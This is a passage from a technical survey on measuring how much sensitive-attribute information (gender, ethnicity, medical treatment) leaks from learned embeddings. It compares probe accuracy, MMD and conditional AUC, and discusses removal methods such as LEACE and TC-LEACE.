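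Before any sensitive information was removed, the nearest-neighbour vote was the best probe for gender, but it beat the neural network by only 0.2 points. The neural network was the best probe for four ethnic groups. The choice of probe mattered much more after removal. When Öztürk and colleagues replaced their linear encoder with a nonlinear one in one experiment, logistic regression predicted gender with 50.8 percent balanced accuracy and the neural network with 50.0 percent, but the nearest-neighbour vote reached 64.3 percent. These embeddings were too poor at recognising faces to be deployed, but they show that a much simpler probe can detect gender information that a deep network misses.

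Across 196 settings of the earlier removal methods, the neural network was the strongest probe in 127 and the support vector classifier in 46. An evaluator who trained only the neural network would have understated the leakage in about a third of the settings. Even logistic regression was the strongest in 14 of the 41 settings where the TEMPER method put a heavy weight on removal. Which probe is strongest therefore depends on the embeddings and on which classifiers the removal method was trained to defeat.

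Reporting the best of several scores biases the result upward. Suppose an embedding contains no information and an evaluator tests nine unrelated probes, each with a standard error of 1 point. The best of them would average 51.5 percent balanced accuracy. The real bias is usually smaller, because probes tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes.

Öztürk and colleagues used label permutation to measure the bias for 179 settings with low readings. They kept every probe's guesses, shuffled the true labels between people 1,000 times so that all photographs of one person still shared a label, and took the best score after each shuffle. For each setting, 97.5 percent of these best scores fell below a threshold. The thresholds were between 50.0 and 51.4 percent for gender and between 25.4 and 25.7 percent for ethnicity, where chance is 25 percent. They did not subtract the bias from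 their readings. They called leakage "near chance" if it was at most 52.5 percent for gender or 27.5 percent for ethnicity, which is somewhat higher than the thresholds. Only four settings of their own method had readings that luck alone could explain.

This correction covers chance variation in the test sample. It cannot reveal information that all the probes missed, and adding more probes might not reveal it either. One earlier method in the comparison cuts each embedding into blocks and shuffles them, which hinders an ordinary classifier because the coordinates no longer have fixed positions. For the larger block sizes, Öztürk and colleagues built an attack that first recovered the original order using knowledge of unprotected embeddings. Leakage then came within 11 percent of its level without any removal. A recipient who knows how the method works can design such an attack, so the evaluator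 should try to design one too.

The probe's training data can matter as much as its type. Öztürk and colleagues trained additional probes on the test collections, splitting each collection into two halves with different people, then training on one half and testing on the other. With these probes, the ethnicity reading for one setting of their method rose from 36.2 to 53.4 percent. None of the settings tested still counted as near chance for ethnicity, as even the two lowest readings were 28.7 and 30.0 percent. For gender, the reading for one setting rose from 51.7 to 53.6 percent, just above the near-chance limit, while another setting that started at 52.2 percent stayed within it. A recipient who can label photographs similar to the ones they want to attack may therefore learn more than the standard test suggests.

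### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models have the opposite worry, that a probe can be too strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, consider probes that predict grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a model's embeddings. A powerful probe might score well because it has learned the grammar itself, and its score would then be weak evidence of what the language model had learned. To check for this, they propose a control task, in which the evaluator gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these labels, so a high score means the probe can memorise them. Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that do much better on the real task than on the control task.

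This worry matters less when the question is what an embedding discloses. A neural network can learn to predict sex from the raw pixels of a photograph, so the photograph discloses the person's sex even though no encoder has made it easier to read. Similarly, a recipient who wants to know someone's illness does not care whether the encoder or the recipient's own classifier made it easy to read. If the probe succeeds on people it was not trained on, the embedding discloses the information.

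The way evaluators split the data also matters. In the language experiments, the same words occur in the training and test data, so memorised labels raise the score. In a proper test for leakage, nobody is in both sets. If the evaluator gives each person a random label, the labels of the test people are unpredictable, and every probe scores at chance on average, however much it can memorise. One of Öztürk and colleagues' neural networks memorised thousands of people, but this barely raised its score on anyone else. After removal with their method, its accuracy for gender was 88.7 percent on the people it had trained on, but its balanced accuracy on unseen people was 51.7 percent.

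Memorisation remains a problem if recordings of the same person are in both the training and test sets, and a control task with one random label per person would detect it. The worry also still applies to questions about how an encoder works or what a simple downstream model will do. A probe that needs four hidden layers and millions of labelled photographs to find ethnicity does not show that a bank's logistic regression would use it.

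The number of labels an attack needs also matters for disclosure, because few recipients have 3 million labelled photographs. Evaluators can account for this by training the strongest available probes on the labels of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people and reporting the score for each, so that a sender can see how many labels a recipient would need. This is more useful than using only weak probes, which would hide what a well-equipped recipient could do.

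## When the two measures agree and when they disagree

MMD and probe accuracy can seem to conflict because of how they are defined, even when an evaluator has estimated MMD correctly and trained several strong probes. A permutation test may leave no doubt that two groups' embeddings differ, although no classifier could correctly predict the group of more than 52 percent of people. MMD can also be practically zero when a classifier could correctly predict the group of about 82 percent.

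### Two searches for a function

Both measures involve a search for a function of the embedding whose values differ between the two groups. *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such distances, each defined as the largest difference in group means over a class of functions. This class is very large for total variation (TV) and limited by the kernel for MMD. A larger class can detect more complicated differences, but it also fits more chance patterns in a sample. Park and colleagues consider the Gaussian kernel's class too small.

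Training a probe is also a search through a set of functions, such as all linear functions or all functions that a certain network can compute. MMD scores a function by a difference between averages, so the size of the function's values matters, and the kernel limits that size. A probe's accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each value falls.

The two searches sometimes find the same rule. For the two overlapping normal distributions, the witness function changes sign exactly where the best classifier changes its prediction, although the MMD is 0.42 and the classifier's accuracy is 69.1 percent.

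With a suitable kernel, MMD equals the probe's balanced accuracy minus 50 percent. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) starts from a trained probe and defines a kernel that is 1/4 if the probe assigns both people to group 0, and zero otherwise. In the three-value example, the best probe guesses group 0 for 80 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1. Squared MMD with this kernel is then ¼ × (0.8² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.01, so MMD is 0.1, and the probe's balanced accuracy is 60 percent. A probe's accuracy therefore gives the MMD for a kernel learned from the data. The measures can disagree because evaluators usually compute MMD with a kernel they chose in advance.

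### A minimum accuracy from MMD

MMD with an ordinary kernel still guarantees a minimum for the accuracy of the best classifier. To see why, write t for the TV between the two groups. In some regions group 0 has more probability than group 1, and this excess adds up to t. Group 1's excess in the other regions also adds up to t. The probability that the groups share cancels out of MMD, so only the two excesses matter. Dividing each excess by t turns it into a probability distribution, and

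MMD² = t² × (average similarity within the first excess + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them).

If the kernel is always between 0 and 1, as the Gaussian kernel is, the expression in brackets is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Therefore MMD is at most √2 × TV, and

best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2 ≥ 1/2 + MMD/(2√2).

This is stricter than the earlier rule that TV is at least half the MMD, which also covers kernels with negative values.

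In the three-value example, the guaranteed accuracy equals the true best accuracy of 60 percent when the kernel is 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise, which gives a squared MMD of 0.08. For the two normal distributions, the true best accuracy is 69.1 percent, and the MMD of 0.421 at bandwidth 1 guarantees 64.9 percent. The guarantee falls to 56.2 percent at bandwidth 0.1 and 53.5 percent at bandwidth 10, and no bandwidth gives more than 64.9 percent.

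The formula is easy to misuse. Adding five Gaussian kernels gave a squared MMD of 0.57 for these distributions, which would seem to guarantee an impossible accuracy of 76.7 percent. Because the summed kernel can be as large as 5, the evaluator must first divide squared MMD by 5, which lowers the guarantee to 61.9 percent. The formula also requires the true MMD, not an estimate. With 100 people per group and no difference between the groups, the biased estimate of squared MMD averages 0.0085, which would seem to guarantee an accuracy of about 53 percent. An evaluator should therefore use the lower end of a confidence interval for the MMD.

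No formula in the other direction gives a maximum accuracy from the MMD. For a Gaussian kernel with a fixed bandwidth, any positive MMD, however small, is compatible with a best accuracy of 100 percent. In the example with the hidden sixth decimal, a classifier can identify everyone's group, but MMD at bandwidth 1 is at most one millionth. To promise a maximum accuracy, a sender would need an additional assumption, such as a limit on how finely the groups' distributions can vary.

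### Equal means and linear probes

The two measures are exactly related if the kernel is the ordinary product x·y and the probe is linear. With this kernel, MMD is the distance between the group means. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that the means are equal if and only if no linear predictor of S has a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for all convex losses, including the one that logistic regression minimizes.

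If all groups have the same mean, a linear predictor with a convex loss does no better than a constant guess. Its average output in each group is its output at that mean, and convexity makes its average loss over the group at least the loss at that average output. Always guessing the output at the mean therefore does at least as well. If the means differ, some linear predictor has a lower logistic loss than the best constant guess, because tilting the predictor slightly from that guess towards the difference in means lowers the loss.

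The theorem establishes exactly what an MMD of zero means with this kernel, but it does not provide a way to convert other MMD values into accuracies. In the earlier example with group averages of 0.7000 and 0.7001, the linear MMD is only 0.0001. A cut-off between the averages still classifies 99.4 percent of people correctly, because the values vary so little within each group.

Belrose and colleagues also give a removal method, LEACE, that makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with S, and reverses the rescaling. For two groups, it removes a single direction. They tested it on language-model embeddings from Bias in Bios. After LEACE was applied, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, and its accuracy in predicting occupation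 fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

A linear classifier can be accurate even when the two groups have equal means, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose everyone in group 0 has the value 0, while 90 percent of group 1 have the value 1 and 10 percent have −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression gives everyone the same probability. But guessing group 1 for every value above 0.5 is right for all of group 0 and 90 percent of group 1, a balanced accuracy of 95 percent. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it would have to give the people at −9 a very low probability of being in group 1, which its loss penalizes heavily.

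He and colleagues note the same limitation for AUC, which is 0.9 in this example if we use the value itself as the score. They also warn about testing on the data that LEACE used to equalise the means. A fully trained logistic regression gives everyone in those data the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5 by construction and is no evidence about other people.

Suppose that an embedding has two coordinates, each with an independent standard normal distribution in the whole population, and that people belong to group 1 if the coordinates have the same sign and to group 0 otherwise. The sign of the coordinates' product then gives each person's group. Both groups have a mean of zero on both coordinates, so the linear MMD is zero and logistic regression does no better than chance. A linear rule that guesses group 1 when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 62.5 percent,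 but training a linear classifier with a convex loss would not find it.

A Gaussian kernel detects the dependence. At bandwidth 1, squared MMD is 0.148, which guarantees that some classifier can reach at least 63.6 percent accuracy. Both MMD and a nonlinear probe show leakage, but the MMD bound greatly understates it, because the best possible accuracy is 100 percent.

Equalising means in a richer set of features, such as one kernel's feature space, defeats only linear classifiers that use those same features, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce the HSIC between S and each encoder's output. They tested it on language-model embeddings of biographies and tweets, using several nonlinear probes and reporting the highest accuracy. The best earlier methods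 left that accuracy 8 to 14 points above the majority rate, while the new method brought it close to that rate. Reducing a kernel measure can therefore defeat nonlinear probes too, but it does not always do so. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, is trained on MMD and still leaves some information that even a linear probe can find.

### A certain but tiny difference

Suppose an embedding is a single number with a standard normal distribution in group 0 and the same distribution shifted by 0.1 in group 1. The best classifier guesses group 1 for everyone above 0.05 and is right 52.0 percent of the time. Squared MMD at bandwidth 1 is 0.0019.

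With 10,000 people from each group, the 5 percent threshold of a permutation test on the biased estimate of squared MMD is roughly 0.00024. The estimate averages 0.0020, about eight times the threshold, so the test is almost certain to detect the difference. An evaluator could report overwhelming evidence of leakage from an embedding that reveals almost nothing about any one person. These results are consistent because the test combines weak evidence from 20,000 people, while the classifier bases each guess on only one person's embedding.

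A shift this small matters more if it affects many coordinates. If each of an embedding's 768 independent coordinates is shifted by 0.1, the best accuracy is 91.7 percent. Squared MMD at the median bandwidth is still only 0.003, close to its value for the single coordinate. Someone who compared the two embeddings by MMD would therefore think they leak similar amounts of information.

### Stripes

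The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, with a classifier doing well while MMD is almost zero. Suppose the density for group 0 is a standard normal density multiplied by 1 + cos(ωz), and the density for group 1 is the same normal density multiplied by 1 − cos(ωz), each rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The groups then form alternating stripes along the line, and a larger ω makes the stripes narrower. The best classifier predicts group 0 wherever cos(ωz) is positive. TV is very close to 2/π, or 0.637, for every ω in the table, so the classifier is right for 81.8 percent of people.

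| ω | Distance between one group's stripes | Best accuracy | Squared MMD, bandwidth 1 | Squared MMD, bandwidth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 81.8% | 0.055 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 81.8% | 0.0003 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 81.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.086 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 81.8% | practically 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

A lemma in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* explains the pattern. We can describe any distribution as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ is a weighted sum of the squared differences between the two groups' waves, where the weight of frequency w is proportional to exp(−σ²w²/2). The groups here differ almost entirely at frequencies near ω. A smaller bandwidth gives more weight to high frequencies, so the last column falls more slowly. But for any fixed bandwidth, narrow enough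 stripes make MMD as small as we like.

The stripes don't have to be narrow for MMD to miss them. At ω = 10, each group's stripes are more than half a standard deviation apart, but squared MMD at bandwidth 1 is far too small to detect with any realistic sample. A probe that assigns each person the most common label among their nearest neighbours would easily detect the stripes. Even at ω = 50, a training set of 10,000 people has about 250 in each stripe near the centre. A linear probe would fail because both groups have a mean of zero.

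At bandwidth 1, MMD also ranks the two examples in the wrong order for judging disclosure. Squared MMD is about seven times as large for the shift of 0.1 as for the stripes at ω = 5, but the best accuracy is 52.0 percent for the shift and 81.8 percent for the stripes.

### More coordinates

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the groups may differ in only a few of them. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* shows that as the number of coordinates grows, the true MMD shrinks towards zero but the error in estimating it stays the same size, so the MMD becomes harder to distinguish from zero. Some researchers had wrongly inferred from the constant error that MMD tests work well in high dimensions.

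The paper also explains why earlier experiments had seemed reassuring. Some of them shifted every coordinate by the same amount, so each new coordinate made the groups easier to tell apart. For a fair comparison, the paper shifts only one coordinate, which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This divergence measures how different two distributions are, and adding irrelevant coordinates does not change it. In simulations with normal distributions where only one coordinate was shifted, the MMD test became less likely to detect the shift as the number of coordinates grew, at every bandwidth tried.

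Other differences disappear faster as the number of coordinates grows. If the groups differ only in the variance of one coordinate, squared MMD at the median bandwidth shrinks roughly with the square of the number of coordinates. For Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than the normal, and a Laplace kernel, squared MMD falls exponentially at the median bandwidth. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) describes a related failure of a distance-based test for dependence between two long vectors. If the vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but none of their coordinates are correlated, the test detects the dependence no more often than it gives false alarms.

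Probes also need more data as coordinates are added. In the example with a shift of 1 in one coordinate and 767 coordinates of noise, the best possible accuracy is 69.1 percent. A simple linear probe compares each new person's embedding with the average embedding of each group. With 100 training people per group, these averages are so noisy that the probe would be right only about 55 percent of the time. The MMD test also usually misses the difference at this sample size, so the two measures would agree, but both would wrongly suggest that there is little leakage. With 10,000 training people per group, the probe's accuracy would rise to about 68 percent.

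### Using a classifier as a test

Like a permutation test of MMD, a probe can also be used to test whether two groups differ at all. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) uses the number of correct guesses on unseen people as the test statistic. If the embeddings do not depend on S and the two groups are equally large, each guess has a 50 percent chance of being correct. With 1,000 independent test people, an accuracy above 52.6 percent is significant at the 5 percent level. With 10,000, the threshold is 50.8 percent.

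They also derive a formula for the probability that the test detects a difference. In the example with a single shift of 0.1, a probe that has learned the best cut-off would produce a significant result about 35 percent of the time with 1,000 people in the test set and 99 percent of the time with 10,000. When the total number of people is fixed, a larger training set gives a better classifier but leaves fewer people for the test.

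The classifier test and the MMD test often agreed in experiments. Both almost always distinguished photographs of positive facial expressions from photographs of negative ones. A classifier test using a small neural network distinguished research papers about Bayesian methods from those about deep learning in every trial, and the MMD test did so in 91 percent of trials.

Counting correct guesses wastes some evidence, because a confident guess counts no more than a doubtful one. Ramdas (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, studies two normal distributions that may differ in their means. A test based on a linear classifier's accuracy gets better at detecting a difference at the best possible rate as data increases, but it may be worse than the best test by a constant factor. By our calculation, comparing the group means directly needs about 2,500 people to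 detect the shift of 0.1 80 percent of the time. Counting correct guesses at the best cut-off needs about 3,900, plus the people needed to train the classifier.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels. If these probabilities are accurate, the test approximates a likelihood-ratio test, which is the most powerful test when both distributions are known. For groups of unequal size, *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests moving the classifier's cut-off so that errors in both groups count equally.

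A more recent extension covers groups that also differ in some other variable, such as age. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reweights the people in one group so that this variable has the same distribution in both groups. If the groups don't differ in any other way, every classifier then has a weighted accuracy of 50 percent. The evaluator has to estimate the weights, and errors in them can look like leakage.

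### Learning the kernel

Liu, Xu and colleagues combine the two approaches by learning a kernel from the data. A neural network converts each point into a set of features, and the kernel depends on how similar two points are in both these features and the original data. They train the network on half of the sample to make squared MMD as large as possible relative to its standard deviation, which makes the test more likely to detect a difference. They then fix the kernel and run a permutation test on the other half.

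The table compares this test with others in which the classifier or the bandwidth was also trained on separate data. It shows the percentage of times each test detected a real difference. "Mean score" is a test that compares the classifier's average output in the two samples.

| Comparison | Classifier accuracy | Mean score | MMD, Gaussian kernel | MMD, learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons | 26 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
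| Real and computer-generated handwritten digits | 65 | 71 | 36 | 99.6 |
| Two collections of photographs of the same kinds of object | 45 | 53 | 32 | 74 |

MMD with a Gaussian kernel did better than classifier accuracy on the particle data but worse on both sets of images. A Gaussian kernel compares points the same way everywhere, while a learned kernel can adapt to different regions. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that a learned kernel also has an advantage over a classifier because a kernel test fixes only the features and uses the test data to find the best function of them, whereas a classifier test applies one fixed function to the test data.

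None of these comparisons involved a sensitive attribute, but the same test works for embeddings of two groups. It can provide evidence that the groups differ, but MMD values are hard to compare across embeddings because each embedding gets its own kernel.

### MMD-B-Fair

In 2023, Deka and Sutherland used both a classifier and a learned kernel to test embeddings from their removal method, MMD-B-Fair. Training lowers the estimated probability that an MMD test detects a difference between the sensitive groups and raises the estimated probability that it detects one between the task outcomes. Both probabilities are between 0 and 1, so neither can dominate training just because its MMD is on a larger scale. When they instead penalised MMD divided by its standard deviation, the embeddings hid the sensitive attribute but predicted the task no better than chance.

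They trained two versions of the method on Adult, COMPAS and Heritage Health, using several weights on removal and ten random starting points for each. One version compares the sensitive groups as a whole, and the other compares them among people with the same outcome. They then trained neural-network probes to predict the sensitive attribute. With enough weight on removal, the probes' accuracy for both versions was at the majority rate, which was 50 percent on the Adult test set, 66 percent on COMPAS and 76 percent on Heritage Health. Probes also scored at the majority rate on embeddings from the competing method sIPM. On embeddings from two others, LAFTR and FCRL, they easily reached 100 percent even with a strong weight on removal.

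Perfect accuracy suggests that the LAFTR and FCRL encoders received the sensitive attribute as an input, since the other columns do not determine everyone's sex, race or age. Either way, the probes show that both methods failed to remove it in these tests. The result for MMD-B-Fair is less clear, because when the groups are unequal in size, a probe may do no better than always guessing the larger group even if the representation still contains information about the attribute.

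Deka and Sutherland also trained a kernel to distinguish the sensitive groups in their own embeddings and ran an MMD test with it on 64 samples at a time. The test still found differences between the groups, and they concluded that such tests are far more sensitive to leakage than accuracy is. They did not run the test on the competing methods' embeddings, so it can't show which method removed the most information about the groups.

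A difference can be detectable in such a small sample even when no one can predict the attribute well. With 64 people per group, comparing the group means would detect a shift of 0.29 standard deviations about half the time, but even the best classifier for that shift would be right only 56 percent of the time. The test shows that some of the sensitive information remained, but an evaluator would need a balanced measure of the probes' performance to judge how much of it a recipient could use.

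Researchers have since looked for function classes that are easier to search and still detect every difference. sIPM uses functions that apply a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the coordinates. Park and colleagues replace the sigmoid with ReLU and prove that the resulting distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The estimation error of this distance shrinks at the same rate as MMD's.

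They also prove that a small measured distance limits the average difference between groups for a much larger class of functions, including predictors that a recipient might train later. This would give a sender some of the protection that a small MMD does not, but the limit weakens quickly as coordinates are added. For functions that are bounded and not too steep, the limit is a constant times the measured distance raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the number of coordinates. A distance of 0.01 raised to this power is 0.22 for three coordinates but 0.99 for 768, so for a typical embedding the theorem provides almost no limit for such functions. The limit is proportional to the distance only for extremely smooth functions, which at 768 coordinates must be differentiable at least 385 times.

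## Leakage among people with the same outcome

Some dependence between an embedding Z and the sensitive attribute S is unavoidable if the outcome W that Z should predict is associated with S. Suppose a lender wants to predict who will repay a loan, and 800 of the 1,000 people in group 1 repay but only 300 of the 1,000 in group 0 do. Someone who knows only W can guess group 1 for everyone who repaid and group 0 for everyone who defaulted. These guesses are right for 800 + 700 = 1,500 of the 2,000 people. An embedding that predicts repayment perfectly therefore lets someone guess S with 75 percent accuracy, even if it contains no other information.

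*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) calls this the fundamental leakage of a task. Predicting an attribute from its correlation with other known facts is called imputation. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared imputation, which doesn't use the model, with four published attacks that query a trained model to infer an attribute. Three of the attacks mostly did worse than imputation, and the fourth did about as well. The success of such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the model leaked anything.

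Conditional leakage is any dependence between the embedding Z and the group S among people with the same outcome W. It is the information about S in Z beyond what can be inferred from W. If there is none, then among people who repaid, every region of the embedding space contains the same share of group 0 as of group 1, and the same holds among people who defaulted.

### The ceiling from the outcome alone

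We can find the AUC that W alone allows by drawing one person from each group at random. In 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of pairs, the member of group 1 repaid and the member of group 0 defaulted. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of pairs, and the two people have the same outcome in the other 38 percent. Ties count as half, so using W as a score for group 1 gives an AUC of 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

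In general, write π₁ and π₀ for the outcome rates in the two groups and β for the difference π₁ − π₀. Then

AUC = ½ + ½ [π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀] = ½ + β/2.

If β is negative, reversing the score gives ½ + |β|/2, which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling.

They prove that without conditional leakage, no score computed from the embedding can exceed this ceiling. Two people with the same outcome then have the same distribution of scores, whatever their groups, so each is equally likely to score higher. For two people with different outcomes, let A be the probability that the one who repaid scores higher. The AUC for S is ½ + β(A − ½). In the lending example, the AUC reaches its maximum of 0.75 when A is 1. An AUC above 0.75 by more than sampling error therefore shows conditional leakage.

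The formula also shows that the ceiling can be too high. If no score from the embedding ranks the outcomes with an AUC above 0.9, an attack on an embedding without conditional leakage can reach an AUC of at most 0.70 for S. An attack that reached 0.73 would therefore be evidence of conditional leakage, even though it is below the ceiling of 0.75.

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) made a similar correction for photographs of people. A classifier given the true labels of the objects in each photograph could guess the person's gender with 67.7 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. Accuracy fell to 60.5 percent after the researchers randomly changed labels until they were only as accurate as an object-recognition model's predictions. Accuracy was 70.5 percent when the classifier used the model's actual predictions, so the model's errors revealed additional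 information about gender.

### Why a score below the ceiling settles nothing

Suppose the lender's embedding has only two values, "high" and "low", distributed as follows:

| Outcome | Group 1, high | Group 1, low | Group 0, high | Group 0, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 500 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Defaulted | 0 | 200 | 200 | 500 |

Half of each group has the value "high", so Z and S are independent. The AUC for S is 0.5 and the MMD between the groups is zero. The embedding still helps predict repayment, because 80 percent of people with "high" repaid, compared with 30 percent of people with "low".

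But a recipient who also knows who repaid can determine group membership with certainty for 500 people. Everyone who repaid and has the value "low" belongs to group 1, and everyone who defaulted and has the value "high" belongs to group 0. The best score computed from Z and W together has an AUC of 0.815, well above the ceiling.

In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) rely on the comparison that fails here. They trained an encoder to transmit information about CelebA photographs, with predicting smiling as the task and gender as the sensitive attribute. A classifier predicted gender from the transmitted embedding with 54.8 percent accuracy, below the 58.0 percent possible from the smiling label alone. They concluded that the embedding reveals no more about gender than the task prediction does.

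This doesn't follow, since the classifier was not given the smiling label and its accuracy was not measured separately for smiling and unsmiling people. The classifier also seems to have been too weak. Another classifier, which was given only the system's predictions of smiling, reached 57.4 percent. A recipient can compute those predictions from the embedding, so a good enough attack on the embedding should do at least as well.

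### Measuring each outcome separately

To measure conditional leakage with MMD, an evaluator compares the groups first among people who repaid, then among people who defaulted. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) adds the two MMDs. With a kernel that is 1 for matching values and 0 otherwise, the MMD in the table is 0.53 among people who repaid and 0.40 among people who defaulted, for a total of 0.93. Since MMD is never negative, the total is zero only if both MMDs are. Reporting them separately is still useful because the estimate for a rare outcome is much less certain. A permutation test should shuffle the group labels only among people with the same outcome, to keep the group sizes at each outcome fixed.

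He and colleagues use a conditional AUC for probes. They train one classifier on both Z and W, compute its AUC for S separately at each outcome, and average the results, weighting each outcome by its number of pairs. A pair is one person from each group with the same outcome. In the table, the AUC is 0.69 for the 800 × 300 pairs who repaid and 0.64 for the 200 × 700 pairs who defaulted, so the conditional AUC is 0.67. Chance is 0.5 whatever the outcome rates, because both people in every pair have the same W.

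The probe must be able to use the embedding differently at each outcome. In the earlier example, a coin toss W decides whether the sender releases a person's true group S or the opposite one as Z, so Z and W together determine S. But a linear probe has to give Z the same weight at both outcomes, so it ranks every pair correctly at one outcome and wrongly at the other, and its conditional AUC is 0.5. A small neural network would reach 1, as would a separate linear probe trained for each outcome.

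### Two linear guarantees that conflict

LEACE, the linear removal method described earlier, gives the groups equal average embeddings. If the groups have different outcome rates, equal overall averages conflict with equal averages among people with the same outcome.

Suppose a coordinate of the embedding is 1 for everyone who repaid and 0 for everyone who defaulted. It has no conditional leakage, but it averages 0.8 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. More generally, if a coordinate's average depends only on the outcome, the group averages differ by β times the difference between the two outcomes' averages. The group averages can be equal only if β is zero or the outcomes have the same average. In the second case, the coordinate is useless to a linear classifier trained in the usual way. He and colleagues prove this for every linear score. They also prove that if β is not zero, an embedding that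 is independent of S and still informative about W must have conditional leakage, as the two-value embedding does.

Equalising the averages can even create leakage. If the sender subtracts 0.5 from the coordinate for everyone in group 1, both groups average 0.3. The coordinate is now 0.5 or −0.5 in group 1, and 1 or 0 in group 0. A linear probe trained in the usual way detects no leakage, but each value occurs in only one group, so anyone who sees a person's coordinate can tell which group that person is in.

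### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues measured the consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the images with a chest tube, 88 percent show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. With the diagnosis as W and the tube as S, β is 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

Their removal method, TC-LEACE, equalises the group averages within each diagnosis instead of overall. It removes at most two directions from the embeddings, one for each diagnosis. The sender needs both labels for the people used to fit the method, but can then apply it to new embeddings without any labels. Earlier methods, such as the one in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), align the groups within each outcome while training the encoder.

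The table gives AUCs on new patients for embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays.

| Prediction | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

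After LEACE, the embeddings passed two common checks. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as LEACE guarantees, and the attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling. But the conditional AUC was 0.771 (95 percent confidence interval 0.744 to 0.797). When the researchers shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data, the conditional AUC exceeded 0.578 in only about 2.5 percent of shuffles.

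LEACE also made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear classifier to detect, especially those already treated with a tube. The classifier's AUC for telling treated collapsed lungs from images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614, while its AUC for untreated ones fell from 0.886 to 0.808. LEACE forces the classifier's average score to be about the same with and without a tube. Because most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, their scores have to come down.

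TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss, with almost the same conditional AUC as LEACE. Its overall AUC is higher because it keeps the association between tubes and the diagnosis, so an evaluator who looked only at the first row of the table would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE is the leakier method. Neither method is safe against a neural network, so a hospital that wanted to hide treatment history would need nonlinear removal or restrictions on who receives the embeddings.

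The researchers also tested a published method for medical embeddings that removes the average difference between the groups, as the subtraction in the lending example does. The method raised a neural network's conditional AUC from 0.877 to 0.944. With embeddings from two other encoders, the increases were 0.066 and 0.142.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than they appear in the table. Each test set had only about 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. Slightly more than half of the pairs in the conditional AUC matched one of these images with one of the 3,174 that showed neither. TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. The study also covers only one medical task and one sensitive attribute.

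### Eighty-five pairs of CelebA labels

He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA with four general-purpose encoders (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and 85 pairs of a task label and a hidden label. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684, and no person appeared in both the training and test data. After LEACE, the average AUCs for each encoder fell within these ranges:

| Attack on the hidden label | Average AUC |
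|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 (by construction) |
| Linear, on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, on new people | 0.863–0.903 |
| Best attacker that also knows W, among people with the same outcome | 0.860–0.900 |

LEACE left between 91.5 and 97.3 percent of the original conditional leakage, measured as AUC above 0.5.

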